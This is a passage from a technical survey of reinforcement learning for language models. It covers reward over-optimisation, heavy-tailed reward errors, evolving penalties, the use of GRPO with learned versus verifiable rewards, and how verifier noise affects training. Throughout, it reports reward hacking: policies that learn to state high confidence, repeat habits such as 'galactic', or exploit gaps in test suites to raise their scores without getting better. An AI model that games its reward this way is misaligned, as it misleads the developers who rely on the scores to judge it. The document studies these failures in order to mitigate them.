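This noise is mild, however, because most of the changed labels concern pairs that the gold model scored nearly equally, and Bradley–Terry training assumes labels are drawn this way. Flipping a third of labels in favour of longer answers could do far more damage. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and trained no policy, so the result applies to PPO only if PPO finds similar responses.

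### When a KL penalty can't limit the damage

In the length example, a large enough $\beta$ keeps the bias in check. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this fails when the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

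The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the reference model nearly all the time and very occasionally gives a response with an enormous error. To raise the average error by about $c$ points, the policy gives responses with errors above a threshold $t$ with probability $c/t$. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X>t)}$$

where $X$ is the error of a response from the reference model. The table works this out for a gain of at least 10 points. The last column gives a stricter measure, the Rényi divergence of order 2.

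| Chance of an error above $t$ | Threshold $t$ | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence | Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 18.4 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 991 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | about 1,000,000 |

With the heavy tail, the same false gain requires less KL as the errors become more extreme, and the KL required approaches zero. A policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high reward under any KL limit while being no better than the reference model. With the light tail, a false gain of 10 points requires about 10 units of KL however extreme the errors are.

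A KL penalty does work under stricter conditions. If error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the quality of the optimal policy grow without limit. Independence is essential, and errors that merely average zero at every level of quality are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero on very good or very bad responses but normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 on middling ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling responses, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average quality back to zero.

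They examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that would score highly on one of the models, but all the sequences they found were very improbable. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 units of KL and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They suggest that Gao and colleagues' policies got worse because error and quality were dependent, though OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails.

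The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. In the first row of the table, the reference model exceeds the threshold once in a billion responses, so an algorithm that learns from sampled responses would almost never encounter such a response. The danger is greater if the policy can reach extreme scores through gradual changes.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on a small reward model's scores. They raised the scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign, to make the reward distribution heavy-tailed. At the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. This keeps the responses in the same order, yet under a KL penalty the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed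 as training continued. Accurate ranking therefore doesn't protect a policy if the gaps between scores are badly distorted. However, the power also flattens the differences between ordinary scores, which may contribute to the collapse.

A penalty based on Rényi divergence mostly prevented the collapse, and the stronger model's score levelled off instead. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so a few responses that have become vastly more likely dominate it, as the table's last column shows. Bounding the reward also rules out this kind of failure because it limits the size of any error. For example, a verifier that returns 0 or 1 can be wrong by at most 1.

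### A bias for confidence, from reward model to policy

Errors in ordinary reward models are less dramatic and easier to learn. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied one such error, a bias towards stated confidence. They appended random confidence scores to RewardBench responses and compared the rewards for the same response with a high score (7 to 10) and a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence versions, even for responses that people had rejected.

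To see whether training passes this bias on, they trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO on 20,480 prompts. In one version none of the prompts asked for a confidence score, and in another a quarter of the single-turn prompts did. They also tried two corrections:

- PPO-M first fine-tunes the reward model on copies of the same response with different confidence scores. It learns to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones.
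- PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward $\hat r$, and adds $2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$, where $\Delta$ is a running average of rewards and $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1.

Under PPO-C, stating high confidence raises a response's reward only if the reward model scores the response above the running average. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points if the response scores one point above that average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below.

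The table gives the expected calibration error for Llama3-8B when it answers without reasoning first. This error measures the gap, in percentage points, between the policy's stated confidence and its actual accuracy.

| Training | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 9.3 | 20.8 | 46.1 | 42.6 |
| PPO, no confidence prompts | 6.8 | 17.3 | 42.5 | 41.1 |
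| PPO with confidence prompts | 9.6 | 22.2 | 54.8 | 45.9 |
| PPO-M | 2.7 | 12.1 | 39.9 | 37.5 |
| PPO-C | 3.2 | 4.6 | 34.9 | 33.4 |

Leng and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B support a narrower claim than their conclusion that PPO makes calibration worse. Ordinary PPO reduced calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons across the six datasets and two ways of answering. The error increased more clearly when the training prompts asked for confidence scores, with the same biased reward model. This fits the covariance formula, because a preference for high scores can affect the gradient directly only if the policy outputs different scores during training.

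Both corrections reduced the error with little loss of general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. However, the corrected models didn't consistently get better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. On SciQ, that measure fell from 0.65 with PPO to 0.61 and 0.59 with the corrections, where 0.5 is chance. Much of the reduction in error probably came from the models stating lower confidence overall.

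### Penalties that follow the policy

Correcting a bias in advance requires knowing about it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for biases while training runs. Every five steps, their method, Dynalize, gives a large language model 32 recent responses with their scores and asks which undesirable habits the reward model seems to be rewarding. That model can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model checks every new response against the list, and the reward becomes

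$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalised habits in } y)$$

A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it any longer.

The policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was trained for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences for clinical counselling, and on readers' preferences between stories for creative writing. Separate benchmarks, MindEval and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, measured quality.

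| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Reward model's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With penalties, the policy scored lower on the reward model, but even its final checkpoint did better on both benchmarks than the best checkpoint trained without them. GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties and also graded the main counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but the pattern was the same with Kimi-K3 as the judge.

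Comparisons miss these habits because they are faults only when repeated across many responses. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A reward model that scores one response at a time can't detect this repetition. In the creative-writing run, habits also spread to the reasoning before the answer, even though the reward model scores only the answer. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

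Dynalize can penalise a habit only after it has appeared, and checking every response takes extra computation. It also makes training rely partly on the model that applies the penalties, rather than on the reward model alone.

### How far do the usual remedies go?

The oldest remedy is the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, as early stopping would. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, in general, a penalty limits the damage a flawed reward can do but does not correct the reward.

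Newer experiments are kinder to the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions with a variant of GRPO and learned reward models. They stopped every run early, according to its win rate, and tuned the strength of each remedy. These are the win rates against reference answers:

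| Remedy, in addition to early stopping | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty improved on early stopping by four to nine points, so here it did more than stop the policy sooner. Gao and colleagues had warned that their finding might depend on the settings.

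Reference resets periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Gradient regularisation drops the KL penalty and penalises the squared length of the policy gradient, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that such peaks are often errors, since small changes to a response seldom change its quality much. In a summarisation run, the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses fell as the gradient shrank. Their proof assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete. The method also gives no protection against a reward that is wrong over a broad region, which could include a uniform preference for longer answers.

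Early stopping takes little effort but needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model. It also prevents the policy from learning anything more. In the counselling experiment, stopping at the best point would have kept the score of 3.69, whereas training longer with penalties reached 3.92.

Ensembles score each response with several reward models and use the average or a more cautious combination. If each of $m$ models has error variance $\tau^2$ and any two have correlated errors with correlation $\rho$, the error variance of the average is

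$$\tau^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big)$$

If the reward models' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models removes 40% of the error variance, and no number of models can remove more than half. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share a bias towards long or confident answers, and a policy can exploit that shared bias for longest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), whose work Aouad and colleagues cite, report in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

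Developers can address the change in the policy's responses directly by collecting new comparisons from the current policy, retraining the reward model and continuing optimisation. If $k$ reward models each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts an additional gain of $\beta_{\text{o}}\, d \log k$. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as reliable for the current policy as the first was for the initial one.

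Retraining the reward model on known failures did not stop the policy from learning bad habits. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new comparisons from the habits that Dynalize had found in counselling, added them to the original 30,000, and trained a new reward model on the combined set. When they trained the policy again with this model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the policy's bad habits were mostly different from those in the first run. The old reward model had a test accuracy of 78.5%, almost the same as the new one's 78.6%. They retrained the reward model only once, between two separate runs, so retraining it repeatedly during a run might work better.

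Developers can also look for failures in the reward model before training the policy. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) generate good responses token by token, choosing the likely continuation that the reward model scores lowest. For bad responses, they choose the highest-scoring one. They then add the wrongly scored examples to the training data with the right labels. For 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward models, this generally improved resistance to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, without reducing the quality of policies trained with PPO. However, those four changes were fixed in advance, and a policy keeps finding new ones during training.

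## Is GRPO restricted to verifiable rewards?

Papers on language-model training often treat GRPO and verifiable rewards as parts of a single method. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Proximal Preference Optimization* that GRPO and three algorithms derived from it "require verifiable reward signals". *SafeGRPO* (2025), on safety training for models that read images, contrasts GRPO with "preference-based methods such as DPO or PPO". Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) state in a footnote to *GOPO* that GRPO was designed for mathematics and logic tasks with rewards of 0 or 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a weaker claim, recommending GRPO for exact pass-or-fail rewards and a rank-based alternative for learned reward models.

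Whether GRPO began with verifiers, whether it needs them and whether it works better with them are separate questions. The formula answers the question of need. GRPO requires one number for each response, and at least two different numbers in a group. Take the earlier group of four answers to 17 × 24, and suppose that a reward model scores them instead of a verifier:

| Answer | Verifier's reward | Advantage | Reward model's score | Advantage |
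|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (correct) | 1 | +1.73 | 2.1 | +1.00 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 | 1.6 | +0.44 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 | 1.4 | +0.22 |
| 308 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.3 | −1.66 |

GRPO computes advantages the same way from either set of scores, but the updates differ. With an accurate verifier, a wrong answer never gets a positive advantage. The reward model ranks the correct answer first, but it also scores the wrong answers 418 and 398 above the group's mean of 1.2, so the update makes them more likely. As the policy improves, the mean rises and these near misses should eventually fall below it.

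Liu, Jiang and colleagues are right on the narrower point that GRPO can't learn directly from a fixed set of preference pairs, as their own method does. GRPO keeps generating new responses, which need scores. But a reward model fitted to the pairs can supply those scores, as such models have for PPO since 2019.

### The first GRPO reward was a learned model

In Shao and colleagues' comparison of training methods, the reward comes from a rule that checks the answer for DPO and rejection sampling, and from a trained model for PPO and GRPO. They trained this reward model from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath base model, using data built with Math-Shepherd, a method that labels solutions without human annotators. The labels came from checking answers by rule.

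The footnote in *GOPO* is therefore right about the tasks but wrong about the reward. A program could have checked the answers, but the reward GRPO received was a network's graded prediction of correctness. The experiment shows that GRPO can learn from such predictions, but it didn't test whether GRPO can learn from a model of human preferences.

Shao and colleagues considered reward models a natural match for GRPO because GRPO compares responses to the same question, and reward models usually learn from such comparisons. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) makes almost the same argument for unit tests, which rank several programs written for one problem. The argument holds for both reward models and unit tests, since either can rank the responses in a group. The paper also wrongly states that DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO with verifiable rewards.

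Shao and colleagues also thought the graded scores were useful. They compared GRPO with online rejection sampling, which trains the policy equally on all its responses that reach the right answer and ignores the rest. GRPO did better on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and they credited its ability to reinforce or penalise each response according to its score. The comparison doesn't show that the learned scores were better than a verifier's rewards, because GRPO would also penalise wrong responses with a verifier.

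They also tried retraining the reward model as the policy changed, which Gao and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for over-optimisation but not tested. They generated new training data from the current policy's responses and continued training the reward model on it, replaying 10% of the historical data. The current policy then became the new reference model. Two rounds improved results on both GSM8K and MATH, with most of the gain in the first round.

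Even so, they warned that all existing methods, including both PPO and GRPO, "fully TRUST" the reward signal, although nobody can guarantee that it is reliable on complex tasks. They cited PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators judged mathematical solutions step by step and about 20% of the annotations were wrong. They called for algorithms that tolerate noisy rewards.

A few months later, DeepSeek chose a learned reward even though it had a working verifier. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) describes training on programming problems with test cases. Some problems had too few tests to cover every case, so a pass or a fail was a noisy signal. DeepSeek trained a reward model on the compiler's results and used its scores in GRPO instead of the raw results. On two in-house sets of LeetCode programming problems, training with the learned reward clearly worked better than training with the raw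 results.

One likely reason is that a network trained on many problems learns what correct programs have in common, so it can give a low score to a wrong program that passes an incomplete test suite. It can also give different scores to programs in a group that all pass or all fail, from which GRPO would otherwise learn nothing.

### How DeepSeek-R1 tied GRPO to verifiers

By the end of 2024, DeepSeek was using rule-based rewards wherever it could. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), rules checked mathematical answers written in a set format, and test cases checked programs. DeepSeek considered such checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For the remaining tasks, a learned reward model compared free-form answers with a reference answer and scored responses that had no reference, such as creative writing. To reduce reward hacking, DeepSeek included the reasoning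 behind each score in the reward model's training data.

The next project used only rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with GRPO directly from the V3 base model. Its reward was the sum of a score for a correct answer and a score for the required format. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning because it had observed that policies hack such models in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process.

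This concern is understandable because a policy trained for as long as R1-Zero has many chances to exploit a reward model's mistakes. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses. The maximum response length was 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later, compared with 1,024 for DeepSeekMath. With rule-based rewards, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the rules also limited the tasks it could be trained on, and DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine.

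R1's success made both GRPO and rule-based rewards popular. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, attributes the prominence of rule-based rewards to R1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits DeepSeek's results with making GRPO and RLVR widely used, and classes GRPO as an RLVR method.

GRPO removes only the value model from PPO. R1-Zero also had no reward model, but that was because DeepSeek used rule-based rewards. Many readers learned about GRPO and rule-based rewards at the same time, which made it easy to confuse their effects. *Sailing by the Stars*, for example, credits GRPO with removing PPO's dependence on both a reward model and a value model.

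PPO can also learn to solve problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, but nearly matched it at $\lambda = 1$. DeepSeek preferred GRPO because PPO needed this extra tuning and a critic.

### Preference rewards in the last 400 steps

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. Its training had also done little to improve its writing or its answers to general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in several stages, the last of which used learned rewards as well as rule-based ones.

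DeepSeek trained two reward models for this stage. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the judgements and kept only pairs with a clear difference. DeepSeek also matched the overall lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. It trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, labelled safe or unsafe. During GRPO, the helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the reasoning too.

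In the final stage of 1,700 steps, DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and added the general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400 steps. It kept this period short because it had found that longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. In its published example, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy got worse at programming-contest problems from Codeforces. Gao and colleagues had seen the same pattern with PPO, so GRPO's group comparison is unlikely to be the cause.

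The scores before and after this stage were:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general instructions) | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user prompts) | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,746 | 2,029 |

The largest gains in percentage points were on general instructions and user prompts, which the preference rewards targeted. The stage also included rule-based training, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from those rewards. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model as the judge, and DeepSeek had built its preference pairs with Arena-Hard's judging prompt, so part of the improvement may be a better fit to how such judges score answers. Still, the preference rewards did no visible harm to mathematics or programming in 400 steps.

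### Learned and judged rewards since R1

DeepSeek still uses GRPO for tasks that no program can check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist model for each domain with GRPO. Rules or test cases can score the tasks that are easy to verify. For the others, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output a single number with the policy itself, which grades responses against rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning to train the policy as a judge.

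DeepSeek reports that having the policy grade its own responses makes the scoring very robust and requires few human annotations, but its description gives no figures comparing this judge with a conventional reward model. The policy may also fail to detect the faults it tends to produce.

DeepSeek-V4 uses GRPO to train specialist models rather than to produce the final model directly. The final model generates its own responses and learns to match the token probabilities that more than ten specialists assign to them. This step replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage of the previous version. Errors in a specialist's reward can still affect the final model, because it learns to imitate the habits that the specialist picked up from those errors.

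Other researchers have also used GRPO with learned rewards. In experiments described earlier, Razin and colleagues ran it with four public reward models, and Li, Zhang and colleagues used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general user prompts. Choi and colleagues call GRPO "less explored" with external reward models, but they also ran it that way on summaries and conversations, as a baseline for their rank-based method.

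*CodeScaler* (2026) revisits the choice DeepSeek faced with its coding model, comparing GRPO training on pass-or-fail test results with training on three learned reward models, using about 24,000 programming problems. Only the CodeScaler reward model did better than the tests; the other two were a general-purpose reward model and another built for code. On two synthetic datasets, CodeScaler's advantage over the tests was 0.6 to 2.2 points, depending on the dataset and the size of the policy.

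*CodeScaler* attributes its success partly to preference data from problems with verified solutions and partly to checks that the response contains valid code. The paper supports DeepSeek's earlier finding that a learned reward can beat an incomplete test suite, but it also shows that most available reward models may not. Both reward models learned from verification results, so they still depended on a verifier.

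A judged reward can also supplement a check. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trains search agents with a variant of GRPO that adds rubric rewards for only some responses. On a benchmark of research reports, one of its models scored 37.5, compared with 34.8 after plain GRPO. But in a test with a 4-billion-parameter agent, giving the rubric reward to every response lowered the score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, from 17.5 to 13.3.

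*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trains a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on graded rubric scores and uses a binary pass-or-fail reward as the control. The researchers expected training to stall with the binary reward, rather than the rubric scores, because every response in many groups would receive the same reward. They replaced such groups in the rubric runs but not in the control, so any difference between the two reflects this resampling as well as the reward.

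### What a verifier contributes

Verifiers need much less memory than a large reward model. R1's helpfulness reward model used the same 671-billion-parameter architecture as R1, plus a layer to output the score. Rule-based checks don't need a model in GPU memory, but running programs can be slow, so DeepSeek schedules the checks while the policy is still generating other responses. PPO with a reward model typically keeps four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the critic and the reward model. GRPO with a verifier needs only the first two, or only the policy if the developer drops the KL penalty. This saving is a good reason to use GRPO with a verifier, but GRPO doesn't require one.

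A verifier's scores also have a fixed scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends GRPO for verifiable rewards because miscalibrated scores from a reward model distort the advantages. This happens only when the miscalibration changes some gaps between scores more than others. Rewards of 0 and 1 have only one gap, so its size can't be wrong relative to others. Equally good responses also get exactly the same score, which leaves no noise between them for GRPO to amplify.

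Verifiers are also often harder to exploit. If a rule compares a number with an answer key, the policy has few ways to earn the reward without getting the number right. DeepSeek's decision to use rules for millions of responses but preference rewards for only 400 steps reflects this difference. But this depends on the quality of the check. DeepSeek's coding team found a learned model more useful than test suites with gaps, and a policy can learn to exploit those gaps just as it can exploit a reward model's bias.

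The lower cost of verifiable rewards and their resistance to exploitation would benefit PPO as much as GRPO. Exact ties between rewards matter more to GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

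## How much random error in a verifier can training tolerate?

Verifiers make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is accepting a wrong response, such as a faulty program that passes an incomplete set of tests. A false negative is rejecting a correct response, such as 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2 and the checker only compares text.

Random errors are the easiest to analyse. A verifier with random errors accepts every wrong response with the same probability, $\delta_{\text{FP}}$, and rejects every correct response with the same probability, $\delta_{\text{FN}}$, regardless of what else the response contains. Few real verifiers have such uniform errors, but researchers can create them by randomly flipping an accurate verifier's verdicts.

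### The gap between correct and wrong responses

Subtracting both error rates from 1 gives the Youden index:

$$J = 1 - \delta_{\text{FP}} - \delta_{\text{FN}}$$

Youden's index is the chance that a verifier accepts a correct response minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a verifier that is more likely to accept a wrong response than a correct one.

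A wrong response has an expected reward of $\delta_{\text{FP}}$, and a correct one has an expected reward of $\delta_{\text{FP}} + J$. Random error therefore adds a constant to every expected reward and shrinks the difference between correct and wrong responses from 1 to $J$. The baseline removes the constant, but the smaller difference remains. This is true for both PPO and GRPO.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which the errors change. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the combined effect. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the verifier accepts a share $q = \delta_{\text{FP}} + Jp$ of its responses, and the rewards have a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a very large group, the average advantage is $(1 - \delta_{\text{FN}} - q)/\sigma$ for a correct response and $(\delta_{\text{FP}} - q)/\sigma$ for a wrong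 one. The difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

Since $\sigma$ is positive, the sign of $J$ determines which responses training favours. The table compares a perfect verifier with one that accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, so $J = 0.7$.

| Policy's success rate | Verifier | Accepted responses that are wrong | Average advantage, correct | Average advantage, wrong | Gap |
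|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Perfect | 0% | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | $J = 0.7$ | 11% | +0.70 | −0.70 | 1.41 |
| 5% | Perfect | 0% | +4.36 | −0.23 | 4.59 |
| 5% | $J = 0.7$ | 70% | +1.95 | −0.10 | 2.05 |

In the last row, 70% of the responses that the verifier accepts are wrong, yet the expected update still favours correct ones. Most accepted responses are wrong only because the policy produces so many wrong ones. The verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and 80% of correct ones. Wrong responses get an advantage of +2.53 when accepted and −0.40 when rejected, so their average advantage is −0.10.

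Individual groups can still reinforce wrong responses. At a 5% success rate, 38% of groups of eight contain at least one false positive and no correct response, and these groups make up 55% of those that produce an update. The verifier was equally likely to accept each response in such a group, so these updates cancel out over many groups.

Averaging out the verifier's random errors takes extra samples. With very large groups, the noisy verifier's expected update is 70% as large as the perfect verifier's at a 50% success rate, and 45% as large at 5%. The advantages have a variance of 1 with either verifier, so estimating the gradient equally precisely takes about twice as many samples at a 50% success rate and five times as many at 5%. The loss is greater on hard problems because false positives raise the standard deviation of rewards, $\sigma$, which removes much of the extra weight that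 GRPO gives to rare successes. The effect is weaker in small groups. With eight responses and a 5% success rate, the difference in average advantage between correct and incorrect responses falls from 2.47 to 1.57, since even a perfect verifier gives every response the same reward in most of these groups.

### Does random error change where training ends?

Rad and colleagues turned the gap into an equation for the policy's progress. For a simplified policy with one correct and one wrong response, exact gradients and no KL penalty, the success rate changes at

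$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $J$ is positive, the success rate rises towards 1. If $J$ is zero it stays where it is, and if $J$ is negative it falls towards 0. They conclude that errors affect the rate of learning but not its "fate", as long as $J$ is above zero. By their estimate, a verifier with $J = 0.5$ needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one.

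That estimate ignores sampling noise, which matters more as $J$ shrinks. Flipping 40% of all verdicts reduces $J$ to 0.2. For a problem that the policy solves half the time, the expected update is then a fifth of its normal size, and estimating the gradient equally precisely takes 25 times as many samples.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. They randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts and trained for two passes over the data, or 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

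| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed close to $J = 0$, as the theory predicts. The claim about fate remains untested because accuracy still depended on $J$ when training stopped. Rad and colleagues leave open whether the runs would have reached the same accuracy with more training.

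The effect in the last row is much larger than expected from such a small negative $J$. At $J = 0.3$ the policy gained at most 3.2 points, while at −0.1 it lost almost all its ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing policy wrote longer responses that exceeded the length limit. The training software gave those responses a reward of 0 regardless of their content, which would have lowered $J$ further.

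### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

The two runs with $J = 0.3$ suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues' theory of the last phase of training predicts the opposite, although they say this result supports it. According to the theory, the share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the verifier makes no false negatives, but only to $1/t$ if it makes some. Once the policy is nearly always right, false negatives keep $\sigma$ high, so the policy's rare real mistakes no longer stand out.

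Their formula for the gap explains the result better, because the policy was far from that last phase. At a success rate of 13%, false negatives alone give a gap of 1.55 and false positives alone give 0.68. The two values are closer in groups of eight, at 0.75 and 0.60, because a verifier that rejects most correct responses leaves many groups with no accepted response.

Which error is worse therefore depends on how often the policy succeeds. At low success rates, false positives outnumber the few real successes. At high success rates, false negatives are worse, because the formula stays the same when "correct" is swapped with "wrong" and "accept" with "reject". Rad and colleagues advise treating false positives as especially dangerous, which suits training on hard problems but not necessarily the end of training on easy ones.

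### Errors shared by a whole group

The formula assumes that the verifier errs independently on each response. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested what happens when responses in a group share verifier errors. They trained two models with GRPO on 374 simple Python problems from the MBPP dataset, with 16 responses per problem and no KL penalty. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the fraction of tests a program passes.

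They flipped 10% of the test results in four ways. The table gives the best validation reward in each case, measured with the correct test results:

| What each random decision flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests for all responses in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for all responses in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
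| One test for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The error rate and the expected reward of any given response are the same in all four noisy rows. Yet errors shared by the whole group lower the score by about one point, while independent errors lower it by three to five. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

The mathematics gives a reason for the difference. Flipping every test result in a group changes each reward from $r$ to $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $f$, the expected advantages are

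$$(1-f)A + f(-A) = (1-2f)A$$

At $f = 0.1$, the expected update keeps its direction and 80% of its size. Independent flips have the same $J$ of 0.8, but they also raise the standard deviation, which shrinks the update further. For pass-or-fail rewards and a policy that is right 95% of the time, Rad and colleagues' formula gives an expected update half its normal size.

Independent errors also create reward differences between equally correct responses. At a 95% success rate, 44% of groups of 16 responses are entirely correct and should produce no update. If the verifier flips the rewards for a whole group, they all become zero and there is still no update. If it instead rejects each response independently with a probability of 10%, more than 80% of these groups receive mixed rewards. GRPO then penalises the rejected responses and reinforces the others, even though all of them are correct.

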